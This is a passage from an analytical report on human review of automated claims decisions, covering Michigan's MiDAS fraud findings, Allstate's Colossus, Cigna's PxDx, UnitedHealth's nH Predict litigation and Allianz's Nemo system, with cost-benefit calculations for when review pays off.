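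From August 2015, the agency required trained staff to investigate and decide every fraud case, contacting the claimant or employer when they needed more information. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The settlement of a separate federal lawsuit addressed problems that human decisions alone would not fix. Under the agreement, described in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017), employers' wage records must allow the agency to assign earnings to particular weeks. The agency must also send fraud findings by mail as well as email and delay collection during appeals. Legislators later cut the maximum penalty from 400% of the overpayment to 100%.

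The state first had to return money it should not have taken. By January 2017 it had repaid about $5.4 million to 2,571 people, and in August it reported that refunds from the reviews totaled more than $20.8 million. According to SBAM, a Michigan small-business association, some of this money came from the fund that held the agency's penalty and interest collections. Michigan Public reported that the fund had grown from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. Legislators had just used $10 million of it to help balance the state budget. Refunds were small relative to the number of reversals, partly because the agency had never collected many of the penalties. In the interim batch, it owed a refund in only 13% of the reversed cases.

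In Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency, a class action that began in 2015, claimants sought compensation for harm that a refund does not make up for, such as losing a home or going bankrupt. The agency had told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits and had concealed nothing, and it later returned the money.

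His lawsuit took far longer. A state appeals court threw it out as filed too late, but the Michigan Supreme Court revived it in April 2019. According to the State of Michigan (2022), that ruling limited the class to people from whom the state had first collected money on or after 9 March 2015. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process, meaning fair treatment before the state takes their property. Two of the three dissenters objected that only the legislature could create such a remedy. The third would have kept an older test that sometimes allowed damages, but would have denied them in this case. The state agreed to settle that October.

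Michigan's Court of Claims approved the $20 million settlement in January 2024, more than nine years after Bauserman's first notice. About 3,000 people shared it, receiving less than $7,000 each on average. The review had covered cases against 49,910 people, so most of those accused received nothing from the settlement. Many of them had suffered no loss, because the finding against them was correct or the agency had collected no money. Kohl, who has represented claimants, reports that in 2024 the agency was still taking wages from some people who had not appealed their findings in time.

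Responsibility was hard to assign. FAST argued that it had built what the state ordered, and CSG argued that it had no power to set policy. The federal court refused to dismiss the claims against either company because several parties can contribute to the same injury. It dropped three managers from the case, including the head of benefit collections, who had no power to stop collection proceedings. It let the claims against Moffet-Massey and Geskey continue, and they appealed. None of these rulings established that a company or an official was liable.

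The people who handled individual files had little power to change the rules, and those who could change them could deny knowing of a problem. Claimants bore the cost first, and the state then paid for the refunds and the Bauserman settlement.

### The replacement system

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency hired Deloitte, a consulting firm, in April 2023 to replace MiDAS. Employers began using the new system, MiUI, on 23 February 2026. The agency had planned to open it to claimants that summer but did so on 9 November, according to its *General MiUI Questions*.

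Briscoe (2026) reports in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system* that the state intends to automate standard procedures so that staff can give complex claims more attention. This resembles exception routing, and how much it helps claimants will depend on which claims count as complex. Under MiDAS, for instance, a missed deadline could lead to an accusation of fraud, even though it looks routine.

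The agency also promises that MiUI will draw on other databases to "accurately identify fraudulent claims." Matching more records could reveal an undeclared job, but it can't show why someone didn't declare it. In its public description, the agency does not explain what an employee must check before finding fraud. An employee's signature would satisfy the requirement for human involvement, but the MiDAS cases suggest asking whether that employee has weekly wage figures, has tried to reach the claimant and can reject the software's conclusion.

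Moving the data took the old system offline for a week. In CBS News' *What Michigan residents can expect from state's new unemployment benefit system*, agency director Jason Palmer said people who could not file during the shutdown would not be penalized. He said they might still get a notice that their claim was late, but staff would be "working through that."

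## Disputed human review at Allstate, Cigna and UnitedHealth

The large American insurers Allstate, Cigna and UnitedHealth all kept a person in the process, whereas Michigan's software could accuse someone of fraud before any employee had opened the file. Critics argued, however, that the insurers' human review was nominal because the reviewer had little power over the result. Cigna and UnitedHealth reject the accusation, and Allstate settled with regulators without admitting or denying fault. The public evidence is stronger against Cigna than against Allstate, and the case against UnitedHealth has yet to reach trial.

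### How Colossus priced an injury

Allstate used a program called Colossus to help value injuries from car accidents, which is difficult partly because pain has no set price. According to the multistate agreement in the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010), Allstate introduced the program in 1995 and 1996, under licence from Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC). Allstate was also redesigning its claims process, because its payments were rising faster than inflation and faster than the rest of the industry's.

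An adjuster, the employee who investigates a claim, entered details of the injury, treatment and prognosis into Colossus through menus. Colossus held about 600 injury profiles and used some 10,000 rules to give each injury a severity score, from zero to hundreds of thousands of points. A curve then converted the points into a dollar range for general damages, which mainly compensate for pain and suffering. The adjuster separately entered medical bills, lost wages, the claimant's share of the blame and any deductions.

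Suppose the curve gives $8,000 to $10,000 for a neck injury. The claimant has $5,000 in bills and lost wages, was 20% at fault, and has already received $1,000 from another source. Adding the $5,000, taking off 20% and then deducting the $1,000 gives a recommendation of $9,400 to $11,000.

Before Allstate made an offer, a more experienced employee, called an evaluation consultant, went through the file with the adjuster and set a second range. The adjuster negotiated within that range unless new information came up. Adjusters could influence the result by choosing what to enter and by raising matters such as a witness's credibility or doubts about whether the accident had caused the injury, but they could not change the curve.

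Every 12 to 18 months, Allstate's head office fitted the curve to recent settlements, separately for each of 119 regions, in a process called tuning. The process Allstate adopted under the agreement relies on a "payment rate", which is the total paid on closed claims divided by the total Colossus recommended for them. If Allstate paid $950,000 on claims that Colossus had valued at $1 million, the rate would be 0.95. Head office generally adjusts the curve when the rate is below 0.98 or above 1.02, so here it would lower the curve until the recommendations came to roughly $950,000.

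Tuning keeps the software in line with what Allstate pays, which may differ from what the injuries are worth. If adjusters bargain hard and claimants accept 5% less than Colossus recommended, the next curve will be lower, and adjusters will start their next negotiations from a lower figure. The target is for no more than half of closed claims to settle above the recommendation, but there is no matching limit on the share that settle below it.

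The choice of past claims matters too. ProgramBusiness, an insurance trade site, reported that examiners found "too much subjectivity" in how Allstate had picked them. A regulator told PropertyCasualty360 (2010) that Colossus had not always reflected regional differences or recent settlements, though he did not object to the software as a concept. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, was more suspicious of Colossus's purpose because CSC had marketed it to insurers by promising significant savings in claims costs.

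### What the regulators checked at Allstate

Four states led the examination, which began in 2009. The examiners spent more than 8,500 hours on it, interviewed over 40 current and former claims employees, and obtained data on nearly two million injury claims. They found no institutional pattern of underpayment, no evidence of impropriety in any particular tuning of Colossus, and no rule that made adjusters settle near its figure, but they concluded that Allstate's managers needed to supervise the program more closely.

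These findings are weaker than one might expect from such a large examination. The regulators had planned a third phase, in which examiners would read individual claim files, but decided it was unnecessary. Those files would have been the best evidence of whether adjusters departed from Colossus when they had good reason to. Without them, the regulators made no finding about whether Allstate had paid any particular claim correctly.

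According to the agreement, Allstate settled more than 90% of its Colossus claims within the "evaluation range". The consultant helped adjusters set that range, with Colossus's value as one consideration. The figure therefore measures how often adjusters stayed within the range, not how closely the consultants followed Colossus when setting it.

Allstate agreed to tell injured people that it might use Colossus, to document the program's tuning, and to have internal auditors check it. It also promised not to make staff settle solely on the basis of Colossus's value, and not to reward them for settling above or below it. CLM reported that the regulators wanted the program to be a guide and not a "controlling factor". The ban on rewards was probably the most useful term for human review, since an adjuster who loses pay by disagreeing with the software has little freedom to disagree.

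In the notice it agreed to send, Allstate argues that the recommendation is "only one factor among many". The auditors mainly checked that staff had entered data accurately and followed the process, so they could find a careless adjuster more easily than a curve that was too low everywhere.

Allstate also paid $10 million into a fund to train state examiners to monitor claims software. None of the money was for claimants. Claims Journal reported that 45 states joined the settlement, while the Consumer Federation of America counted 47 insurance commissioners who signed it.

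### Cigna's refusals in batches

In the autumn of 2021, a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, was short of vitamin D. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, one of the doctors it employs to review claims, had signed the denial letter. The news outlets ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that the same doctor had refused about 60,000 claims in one month.

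Cigna used a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", to check claims. The company listed the illnesses for which it would pay for each test or treatment. Software compared the procedure on each claim with the diagnosis and sent mismatches to a medical director, who refused them in batches with one electronic signature. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors saw no patient records. "We literally click and submit," one said, adding that 50 cases took about 10 seconds.

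Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created PxDx to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims that carried the correct diagnosis codes. It called the description of doctors refusing claims without examining them "incorrect", but would not give further details. Cigna also pointed out that patients had already received the care by the time it reviewed the claim, though in a case like van Terheyden's this leaves the patient with the bill.

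Cigna's account does not fit the best-documented example, though it could be partly right, since a list that sorts claims can speed up some payments as well as some refusals. In 2014 the company considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. According to an internal presentation, Cigna was then paying every claim for the test without review, so the list could hardly make those payments faster. Cigna's officials expected the change to produce more than 17,800 new refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, and they added the test.

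### What 1.2 seconds can show

According to internal documents that ProPublica saw, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The total is plausible, because Cigna's monthly scorecards showed that three doctors alone refused more than 264,000 claims over two months early that year. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals would take 100 hours, and the busiest doctor's 121,000 would take about 40 hours, or roughly an hour per working day. However, all these numbers come from Cigna's own records as reporters saw them. Former Cigna doctors said the scorecards counted refusals, and Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the figures.

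The 1.2 seconds is an average, so the time doctors spent on each claim may have varied. A doctor could reach that average by taking one minute to sign off a batch of 50 claims, or by spending two minutes on one file in every 100 and no time on the other 99. At that average, the doctors could have spent two minutes or more on at most 1% of the files. If the figure is right, Cigna's doctors did not individually review these refusals in any ordinary sense.

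The speed of the reviews does not show how many of the refusals were wrong. If a plan clearly excludes a test for a certain condition, a doctor can correctly refuse it in a second. The documents also do not give the total number of claims PxDx approved, so they cannot show what share it refused.

Van Terheyden's appeals are one example of how hard an error was to correct. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he had one. In June 2022, about seven months after the test, an independent reviewer ruled that it had been justified, and Cigna paid. Few people would go that far for $350. Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PxDx refusal, which would leave 285,000 of 300,000 refusals unchallenged.

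### Why a real review protected small claims

Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim in the usual way, with a nurse screening it and a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna had found it less expensive to pay claims for cheap tests than to review them. For the nerve test, a saving of $2.4 million on 17,800 refusals is about $135 per refusal. If a proper review had cost even $200, reviewing all the claims would have cost nearly $3.6 million, and Cigna would have lost money by refusing them.

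Requiring a doctor's review had therefore protected patients with small claims, even when no doctor looked at their files, because it made refusing those claims unprofitable. Patients lost this protection when doctors signed refusals in batches, though the letters still carried a doctor's name.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team built the system, argued that Cigna had a right to refuse these claims and that having doctors check each one would only add to the cost of medicine. This is a serious argument for automation, because if the list is medically sound, a doctor who opens the file will usually reach the same answer, and patients gain when insurers stop paying for useless tests. Because the argument depends on the list, Cigna should have tested it. Having doctors read 300 randomly chosen refusals in full, at $300 each, would have cost $90,000, a small part of what the company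 expected to save in a year on the nerve test alone.

In July 2023, patients filed a proposed class action over PxDx in a federal court in California. In March 2025, the judge dismissed part of the case and allowed the rest to continue.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

The UnitedHealth case is included here, although its claims are not low-value, because it directly concerns whether doctors or software made the decisions. The claims are for nursing or rehabilitation that patients need after leaving hospital, covered by Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the public health insurance for older Americans. A refusal can end a patient's cover in the middle of a stay, so the patient must pay or leave.

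Customers and families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023 over a program called nH Predict, which compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much care the patient will need. They allege that UnitedHealth used the estimate to decide coverage regardless of what the patient's own doctor recommended, according to the summary of their complaint in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). They also allege that staff had to follow the program's "rigid criteria" or risk being fired.

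UnitedHealth describes a quite different process in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Its subsidiary naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but not refuse it. They send doubtful cases to one of about 122 physicians. The company says only these physicians refuse care on medical grounds, after considering each patient individually and without relying on nH Predict. Coordinators use nH Predict to plan discharges and to help set dates for reviewing whether patients still need to stay.

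UnitedHealth now accepts that coordinators use nH Predict and disputes only whether the program determines refusals. The court recorded a different, earlier position in its 2025 ruling, where it cited a July 2024 brief and noted that UnitedHealth "denies any use of nH Predict". The brief may have made a narrower point than the court's summary suggests.

On paper, this is protective exception routing, since the software makes no refusals and every doubtful case goes to a doctor. But the program could still affect refusals by influencing when reviews happen. Suppose it predicts a 14-day stay and the coordinator schedules a review for day 14. The physician may judge the file freely, but sees it that day only because of the prediction. Had the review come on day 20, the patient might have had six more days of care before anyone questioned the stay. The company says coordinators use their own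 clinical judgment to set the schedule. One could test this by checking its records for how often coordinators moved the review date and whether refusals cluster around the predicted discharge date.

### The 90% figure

The plaintiffs allege that appeals reverse more than 90% of the refusals and that UnitedHealth therefore knew nH Predict was inaccurate. The company denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) adds that part of the complaint's passage on reversals seems to draw on market-wide data that include other insurers' plans.

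Even if the figure is right for UnitedHealth, it measures how often refusals were reversed when patients appealed, not how often the company's decisions were wrong overall. The court's ruling does not include the number of patients who appealed.

Two other allegations by the plaintiffs make the number even harder to interpret. They claim that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal soon after a patient won an appeal, so one patient could account for several reversals. They also claim that it paid the few cases that reached the last stages to end them. If so, some reversals happened because UnitedHealth wanted to avoid a ruling, and they are weak evidence that the original refusal was wrong.

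### What remains of the lawsuit

In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth, including one of bad faith, because federal Medicare law overrides state law on how insurers decide coverage. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. Both rest on plan documents in which UnitedHealth told customers that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make coverage decisions. The court can decide whether UnitedHealth kept that promise without ruling on whether any patient needed more care.

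None of the plaintiffs had completed Medicare's four levels of appeal, as is normally required before suing. The judge excused them because, if their allegations were true, the company had made the appeals process futile and patients had suffered harm that later payment could not repair.

Much of the dispute since then has been over documents. UnitedHealth resisted requests for material on the design of nH Predict and for employees' pay and disciplinary records, calling the requests irrelevant and burdensome. The pay and disciplinary records would help show whether staff could disagree with the program without being punished. On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge granted the plaintiffs' requests wholly or partly in six of seven categories, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Chipman and Graham (2026), in *AI in insurance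 coverage decisions*, say the court was willing to allow this search because the plaintiffs focused on whether the insurer had kept its contractual promises.

In the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth customers would have paid less for their insurance had they known that software would replace the promised human reviewers. One measure of their loss is therefore the amount they overpaid in premiums, which could apply to customers across the class. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the "filed rate doctrine", which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs objected that the company had known about their theory of damages for years.

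UnitedHealth again denied the main allegations on 4 September 2026, when no court had yet certified the case as a class action. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to request certification. The court expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began. Between the filings of February and September 2026, estate representatives replaced two of the elderly plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and William Hull.

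### Who answers for a signature

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely control, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish drew her main examples from aviation and nuclear power, where operators could see only part of what an automated system was doing when it failed.

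Cigna's medical directors fit this description in some respects. Their names were on the letters, and ProPublica published the names and totals of three of them, while the company lawyers who had reportedly approved the system remained anonymous. But the doctors did not take all the blame. Muney publicly defended the design under his own name, and patients sued Cigna. State regulators pursued Allstate rather than its adjusters, and the Minnesota plaintiffs are suing UnitedHealth and two of its subsidiaries. In these disputes, the people who signed have mainly risked their reputations, while the companies have faced the legal risk.

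Reviewers should still bear some responsibility. A doctor has a licence and professional duties, and can ask for the file or refuse to sign. Reviewers who are never held responsible for what they sign have no personal reason to object. But a Cigna doctor who refused would probably have changed little, because the company could pass the batch to a colleague. It would be fair to hold doctors responsible for signing medical refusals they had not read, since that was within their control, and to hold whoever wrote the list responsible for its mistakes.

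The same test, asking who could have changed the part that went wrong, also separates insurers from their suppliers.

| System | What the reviewer could change | What the reviewer could not change | Who could change that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus | The details entered and, with a consultant, the range for offers | The severity rules and the curve | CSC for the rules, Allstate for the curve |
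| PxDx | At most a single refusal, without seeing the file | The list and the number of cases | Cigna |
| nH Predict, by UnitedHealth's account | The review date and the decision on care | The program's estimate | naviHealth |

CSC wrote Colossus and advised Allstate on tuning it, but under the 2010 process Allstate made the final decision on each curve. If a rule in Colossus gave too few points to a certain injury, CSC would be the obvious party to hold responsible, particularly since the fault could affect every insurer that used the rule. CSC would have a good defence if Allstate had tuned the curve on badly chosen claims. The regulators' agreement placed duties only on Allstate, although claimants in Arkansas had named CSC in a lawsuit over the program.

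Some insurers own the systems or companies that review their claims. Cigna developed PxDx itself, and a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought naviHealth in 2020. NaviHealth also serves other insurers, which may be held responsible for reviews that a competitor's subsidiary carried out for them.

In all three cases the insurer had the most control. It chose the software, set its reviewers' workload, and kept the money when a claimant gave up. It could also see patterns that no single reviewer could. A Cigna doctor knew their own signing speed, but the company had scorecards covering all its doctors.

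An insurer can respond, as UnitedHealth does, that qualified people made the decisions independently. It must then show that they had enough time to read the file and faced no penalty for disagreeing. The surviving claims may force UnitedHealth to show this, but only because it promised in its plan documents that people would decide. If an insurer removed that promise from next year's documents, its future customers could not make this argument unless a statute required a human decision.

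## Allianz's food-spoilage and pet claims, and the cost of reviewing each one

UnitedHealth's customers can still sue because the insurer told them that people would make coverage decisions. Allianz has made a similar promise about its Australian food-spoilage claims. "By design, payout decisions are never automated," said Maria Janssen, chief transformation officer at Allianz Services, in November 2025. That year, software handled about half of the group's German pet insurance claims without an employee. Both designs are defensible, because an employee's time costs money and a claim for AUD 250 justifies only a few minutes of it.

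### Seven agents and one employee

Allianz calls the Australian system Project Nemo. It has seven "agents", AI programs that each carry out one task. Four handle the cover, weather, fraud and payment steps in Laura's claim, described at the start. A planner agent starts the process and receives the payment figure, while a cyber agent oversees data security. The audit agent then summarizes the others' decisions, and an employee uses this summary to decide whether to pay.

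The name "audit agent" could mislead, because an auditor is normally independent of the work under review and this agent is part of the same system. If the weather agent looks up the wrong suburb and the audit agent only summarises its answer, the employee will read about a storm that missed Laura's house. The audit agent could catch the mistake if it checked the weather data again. Allianz writes that the agent "reviews the process" but does not explain how.

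Nemo, Allianz's software, handles claims under AUD 500. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*, published in March 2026, reports that 95% of food claims are for no more than that amount. The software takes less than five minutes, but settling a claim still takes hours or up to a day. Most of that time must pass after the software has finished, while the claim waits for an employee, the employee reads it or the payment goes through. Allianz gives no figure for how long employees spend on each claim.

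Allianz's figures for the time saved don't fully agree. In November 2025 it reported an 80% reduction for claims that had taken four days or more. An 80% cut from four days leaves about 19 hours. In March 2026 it said the time had fallen from around seven days to less than one, a cut of at least 86%. In its April award announcement for the system, Allianz Australia (2026) wrote that Nemo "has the potential to" cut average times by around 80% and that the company had piloted it in Australia. The differences may come from different groups of claims or different dates. Insurance News' *AI trial provides blueprint for future, Allianz says* also gives 80%, but it attributes the figure to the company, so it isn't independent confirmation.

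All of these figures measure speed. Allianz's accounts of Nemo and of its pet claims give no error or override rates. The company has published an accuracy figure for at least one other tool, EKA, a search assistant for call-centre staff, which it says is more than 90% accurate on common queries. It probably has such data for Nemo too, since its managers use dashboards that compare the software's outputs with actual claim outcomes.

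### Pet claims that no employee sees

In German pet insurance, the customer uploads a document such as a vet's invoice, and software converts the image into text. AI models then check details such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy. If the result is uncertain, the system sends the claim to an employee, a form of exception routing. In 2025 Allianz processed 49.7% of these claims fully automatically, and customers with simple claims got their money within a few hours.

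Fiedler (2026), in *Allianz Versicherungs-AG überarbeitet Tierkrankenversicherung und erweitert Tarifstruktur*, reports that Allianz can automatically process and pay more than 40% of digitally submitted invoices within a few hours. This lower figure does not contradict the 49.7%, because it covers only digital invoices and includes a time limit.

Pet claims suit automation better than food-spoilage claims in one respect, because a vet's invoice states the date, treatment and price and comes from someone other than the claimant. Food-spoilage claims have no equivalent invoice, so they depend more on the customer's photos, receipts and honesty.

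The rules are harder to apply than the paperwork is to process, though. According to Fiedler, Allianz's 2026 range has eight tariffs each for dogs, cats and horses. Customers can choose to pay 10% or 20% of each invoice themselves, up to a cap, and the waiting period before cover begins does not apply after an accident. If the software ignored that exception and could refuse claims by itself, it would reject the claim for every newly insured dog that had been hit by a car. Its confidence score would be high each time, so none of these claims would reach an employee.

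Allianz does not say whether the system can refuse or reduce a pet claim without an employee. In a March 2026 Q&A, Allianz mentions "regular sample checks by staff", which could expose a fault like this one. It does not say how large the samples are or what the checks have found.

### What Allianz means by a human in the loop

In November 2025 Janssen called human-in-the-loop "a core principle across all our AI applications". In the same article, Allianz said this meant that AI speeds up routine steps while experienced professionals "review and confirm outcomes". As Allianz described it, Nemo had a human in the loop in the strict sense used here. The pet claims had no human in the loop in that sense, and software was already paying many of them when Janssen spoke.

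The wording has since loosened. In January 2026, when Allianz announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic, it described the principle as employees taking over "especially in sensitive or very complex cases". By March it had defined human-in-the-loop oversight as designated people who monitor the use of AI and can intervene or correct outcomes, which describes a human on the loop. In the March questions and answers, Allianz calls employees "the final decisionmakers" and also lists automatic payout of pet claims. Both can be true only if "final" means that an employee may overrule the software later.

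Allianz may always have used the term loosely. It has registered more than 900 AI uses across the group (Allianz, 2026), and a principle that covers everything from call-centre searches to claim payments will be vague. A customer who read the November statement could still reasonably have expected a person to approve each claim.

It is also unclear whether Nemo has changed. In March, Allianz wrote that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers, who are trained to challenge the AI's recommendations. It did not say whether an employee still approves every payment. If employees now see only the potential rejections, Nemo has moved from a human in the loop to exception routing, though Allianz has not announced this change.

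Allianz could face pressure to pay these claims without an employee's approval. At a company event in July 2026, board member Sirma Boshnakova said AI would let Allianz be there for customers on Sunday evenings "even when no employees are working" (Stockheim, *Trust as a Strategy*, 2026). She was speaking about service in general, but a customer whose freezer thaws on a Sunday evening can't be paid immediately if an employee must approve the payment and none is working.

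### When a review is worth its cost

Whether customers lose out under the looser arrangement depends on how many mistakes a reviewer would have corrected. A short calculation shows what information is needed to find out.

Suppose software decides a claim wrongly with probability e, and each wrong decision causes a loss L. Without review, the expected loss per claim is e·L. A reviewer who catches a share d of the wrong decisions reduces this to e·(1 − d)·L. The review costs c, however, and the reviewer will sometimes overturn a decision that was right. If that happens to a share f of the right decisions, at a loss of M each time, it adds (1 − e)·f·M. Review is worthwhile when the total with it is lower than e·L, which simplifies to:

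e·d·L > c + (1 − e)·f·M

The left side is the loss a reviewer prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the loss from new mistakes.

This example assumes a claim for AUD 250, software that is wrong 4% of the time, and reviewers who catch half of its errors but wrongly overturn 1% of its correct decisions. It also assumes that any mistake costs AUD 250. On average, review then prevents 0.04 × 0.5 × 250 = AUD 5.00 of loss per claim and introduces 0.96 × 0.01 × 250 = AUD 2.40. Review therefore saves money only if it costs less than the difference, AUD 2.60 per claim. If an employee costs AUD 60 an hour, that amount pays for 2.6 minutes of work.

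These inputs are illustrative because Allianz has published none of them, and the answer depends heavily on some of them. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest the same.

| Assumption | Loss prevented | Loss introduced | Longest worthwhile review |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | AUD 5.00 | AUD 2.40 | 2.6 minutes |
| Software wrong 10% of the time | AUD 12.50 | AUD 2.25 | 10.3 minutes |
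| Software wrong 2% of the time | AUD 2.50 | AUD 2.45 | 3 seconds |
| Reviewers catch 25% of errors | AUD 2.50 | AUD 2.40 | 6 seconds |
| Reviewers overturn 3% of correct decisions | AUD 5.00 | AUD 7.20 | None |
| An error costs AUD 5,000 | AUD 100.00 | AUD 2.40 | 98 minutes |

When the software is wrong only 2% of the time, review is barely worthwhile even if it is free, because reviewers see 49 correct decisions for every wrong one and so have many more chances to spoil a good decision than to fix a bad one. This is the strongest argument for fully automating small claims, and it holds whatever reviewers are paid. However, it depends on the software being that accurate, which an insurer has to verify. The share of the software's mistakes that reviewers catch matters just as much. An insurer should take that figure from tests of real reviewers, since experiments have measured how often people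 miss a machine's mistakes.

The last row of the table represents a false finding of fraud. The claimant loses the AUD 250 and may also have trouble getting insurance, spend weeks contesting the accusation or worry about prosecution. If the total harm is valued at AUD 5,000, a review of up to 98 minutes pays for itself. This row assumes that 4% of fraud findings are wrong, which may be too low, since Michigan reversed 85% of the unappealed findings its computer had made alone. If a 15-minute phone call would catch the same half of the errors, there is no reason to spend longer.

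The way Allianz's British business handles suspected fraud fits this result. Emerj's *Artificial Intelligence at Allianz Two Use Cases* describes Incognito, a tool that flags suspicious claims and refers them to a fraud expert, who investigates before anyone decides. Emerj reports £37.7 million in fraud savings in the first half of 2024. Estimating e would require the number of honest customers who came under suspicion, which a savings figure does not include.

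The formula also does not specify whose losses count. An insurer that counted only its own money would put L near zero for wrongful refusals and review only payments. The example above weighs the customer's and the insurer's losses equally. One could reasonably count a wrongful refusal double, since the customer needs the money more. With L at AUD 500 and M still at AUD 250, the longest worthwhile review rises to 7.6 minutes.

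Waiting also has a cost, which weakens the case for review. If each claimant would give up AUD 3 to be paid today instead of tomorrow, and review delays payment by a day, the delay alone outweighs the AUD 2.60 benefit in the basic example.

### Ten thousand claims after a storm

A storm might produce 10,000 food claims, slightly more than Suncorp received in the two months after ex-Tropical Cyclone Alfred. Reviewing each for three minutes would take 500 hours and cost AUD 30,000. If the average claim is AUD 250, that is 1.2% of the AUD 2.5 million claimed. An insurer could afford this, even though each review in the basic example costs 40 cents more than it is worth.

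Finding 500 hours of staff time in the week the claims arrive is harder. An employee who reviews claims for seven hours a day can finish 140, so ten employees can review 1,400 a day. If 2,000 claims arrive each day for five days, 3,000 will still be waiting at the end of the fifth day. Clearing them will take about two more days. Keeping up from the start would take 15 employees, who might otherwise be helping customers with damaged roofs.

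An insurer can also keep up by reviewing faster. At 90 seconds per claim, the same ten employees would have no backlog. But if hurrying reduced their catch rate from 50% to 25%, each review would prevent AUD 2.50 of loss, introduce AUD 2.40 of new loss and cost AUD 1.50 in wages. The net loss would rise from AUD 0.40 to AUD 1.40 per claim. Review would be nominal at the 1.2 seconds per claim that ProPublica reported for Cigna's doctors, a pace at which one person could sign off all 10,000 claims in 3 hours and 20 minutes.

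The quality of human review therefore depends partly on having spare staff. Thomas Baach, a managing director at Allianz Technology, presented Nemo as a way to "free up capacity to focus on the big stuff". Insurers can also use automation to employ fewer people. Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs* (2026) reports such plans at Allianz Partners, the group's travel insurance and assistance business, as it adopts AI. Travel Weekly's *AI is shortening Allianz's insurance claims process* reports that AI reviews most claims there and recommends them for approval. Allianz Partners does not run Nemo, so we can't infer from its plans how many people review food claims. But any insurer that keeps only the staff it needs in calm weather will be short of reviewers after a storm.

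### Which claims to send to a person

The average error rate hides large differences between claims. A claim with a clear receipt from a suburb with a documented power cut is less likely to go wrong than one with blurred photos and no matching weather record. Rearranging the formula gives the risk of error above which a particular claim deserves a review:

e > (c + f·M) / (d·L + f·M)

With the same assumptions and a three-minute review, the threshold is 4.3% for an AUD 250 claim and 3.1% for an AUD 500 claim. It is 0.9% for a fraud finding that would cost an innocent person AUD 5,000, even if the review takes 20 minutes. An insurer that uses one confidence threshold for every claim will therefore review too many ordinary payments or too few fraud findings.

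Sending only the doubtful claims to a reviewer can work better than reviewing every claim. Suppose 8,000 of the 10,000 storm claims are straightforward and have an error rate of 1%, while the other 2,000 are doubtful and have an error rate of 16%. The average error rate is still 4%, or 400 errors.

| | Review all 10,000 | Review the 2,000 doubtful claims |
|---|---|---|
| Review time | 500 hours | 100 hours |
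| Software errors corrected | 200 | 160 |
| Correct decisions wrongly overturned | 96 | 17 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 296 | 257 |
| Net benefit | −AUD 4,000 | About AUD 29,800 |

Sending only the doubtful claims to reviewers leaves fewer people with a wrong decision than reviewing every claim, and it takes a fifth of the time. Reviewing the other 8,000 claims corrects another 40 errors but introduces 79 new ones.

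The result depends on how well the software identifies doubtful claims. Of the decisions it scores as 99% certain, about 1 in 100 should be wrong, and an insurer has to check this against real outcomes. Systematic errors remain a problem, since the software could classify every claim from a suburb missing from the weather data as "straightforward".

If customers learn that claims under AUD 500 get little scrutiny, some will file false claims for AUD 480, and the error rate that justified the threshold will no longer hold. Occasionally sending a randomly chosen small claim to a human reviewer makes filing false claims riskier.

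### What a one-sided review leaves unchecked

Routing by outcome is simpler than routing by confidence, and Allianz's statements suggest two ways to do it. Read literally, Janssen's promise that payout decisions are never automated covers only payments, so an insurer could keep it and still let software refuse claims without human review. The March statement about escalating potential rejections covers only refusals, which would still allow claims to be paid automatically.

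Reviewing only payments mainly protects the insurer. It catches overpayments, but reviewers never see the claims that the software wrongly refuses. For the claimant this is the worst available design, because the company can truthfully advertise that a person approves every payment.

Reviewing only refusals is much better for claimants and often sensible for the insurer. If the software overpaid 1% of the 10,000 storm claims by AUD 250 each, the insurer would lose AUD 25,000, less than the AUD 30,000 it would spend on reviewing every claim. Some of the remaining errors still harm customers, however, because an underpaid claim counts as a payment and so is not reviewed.

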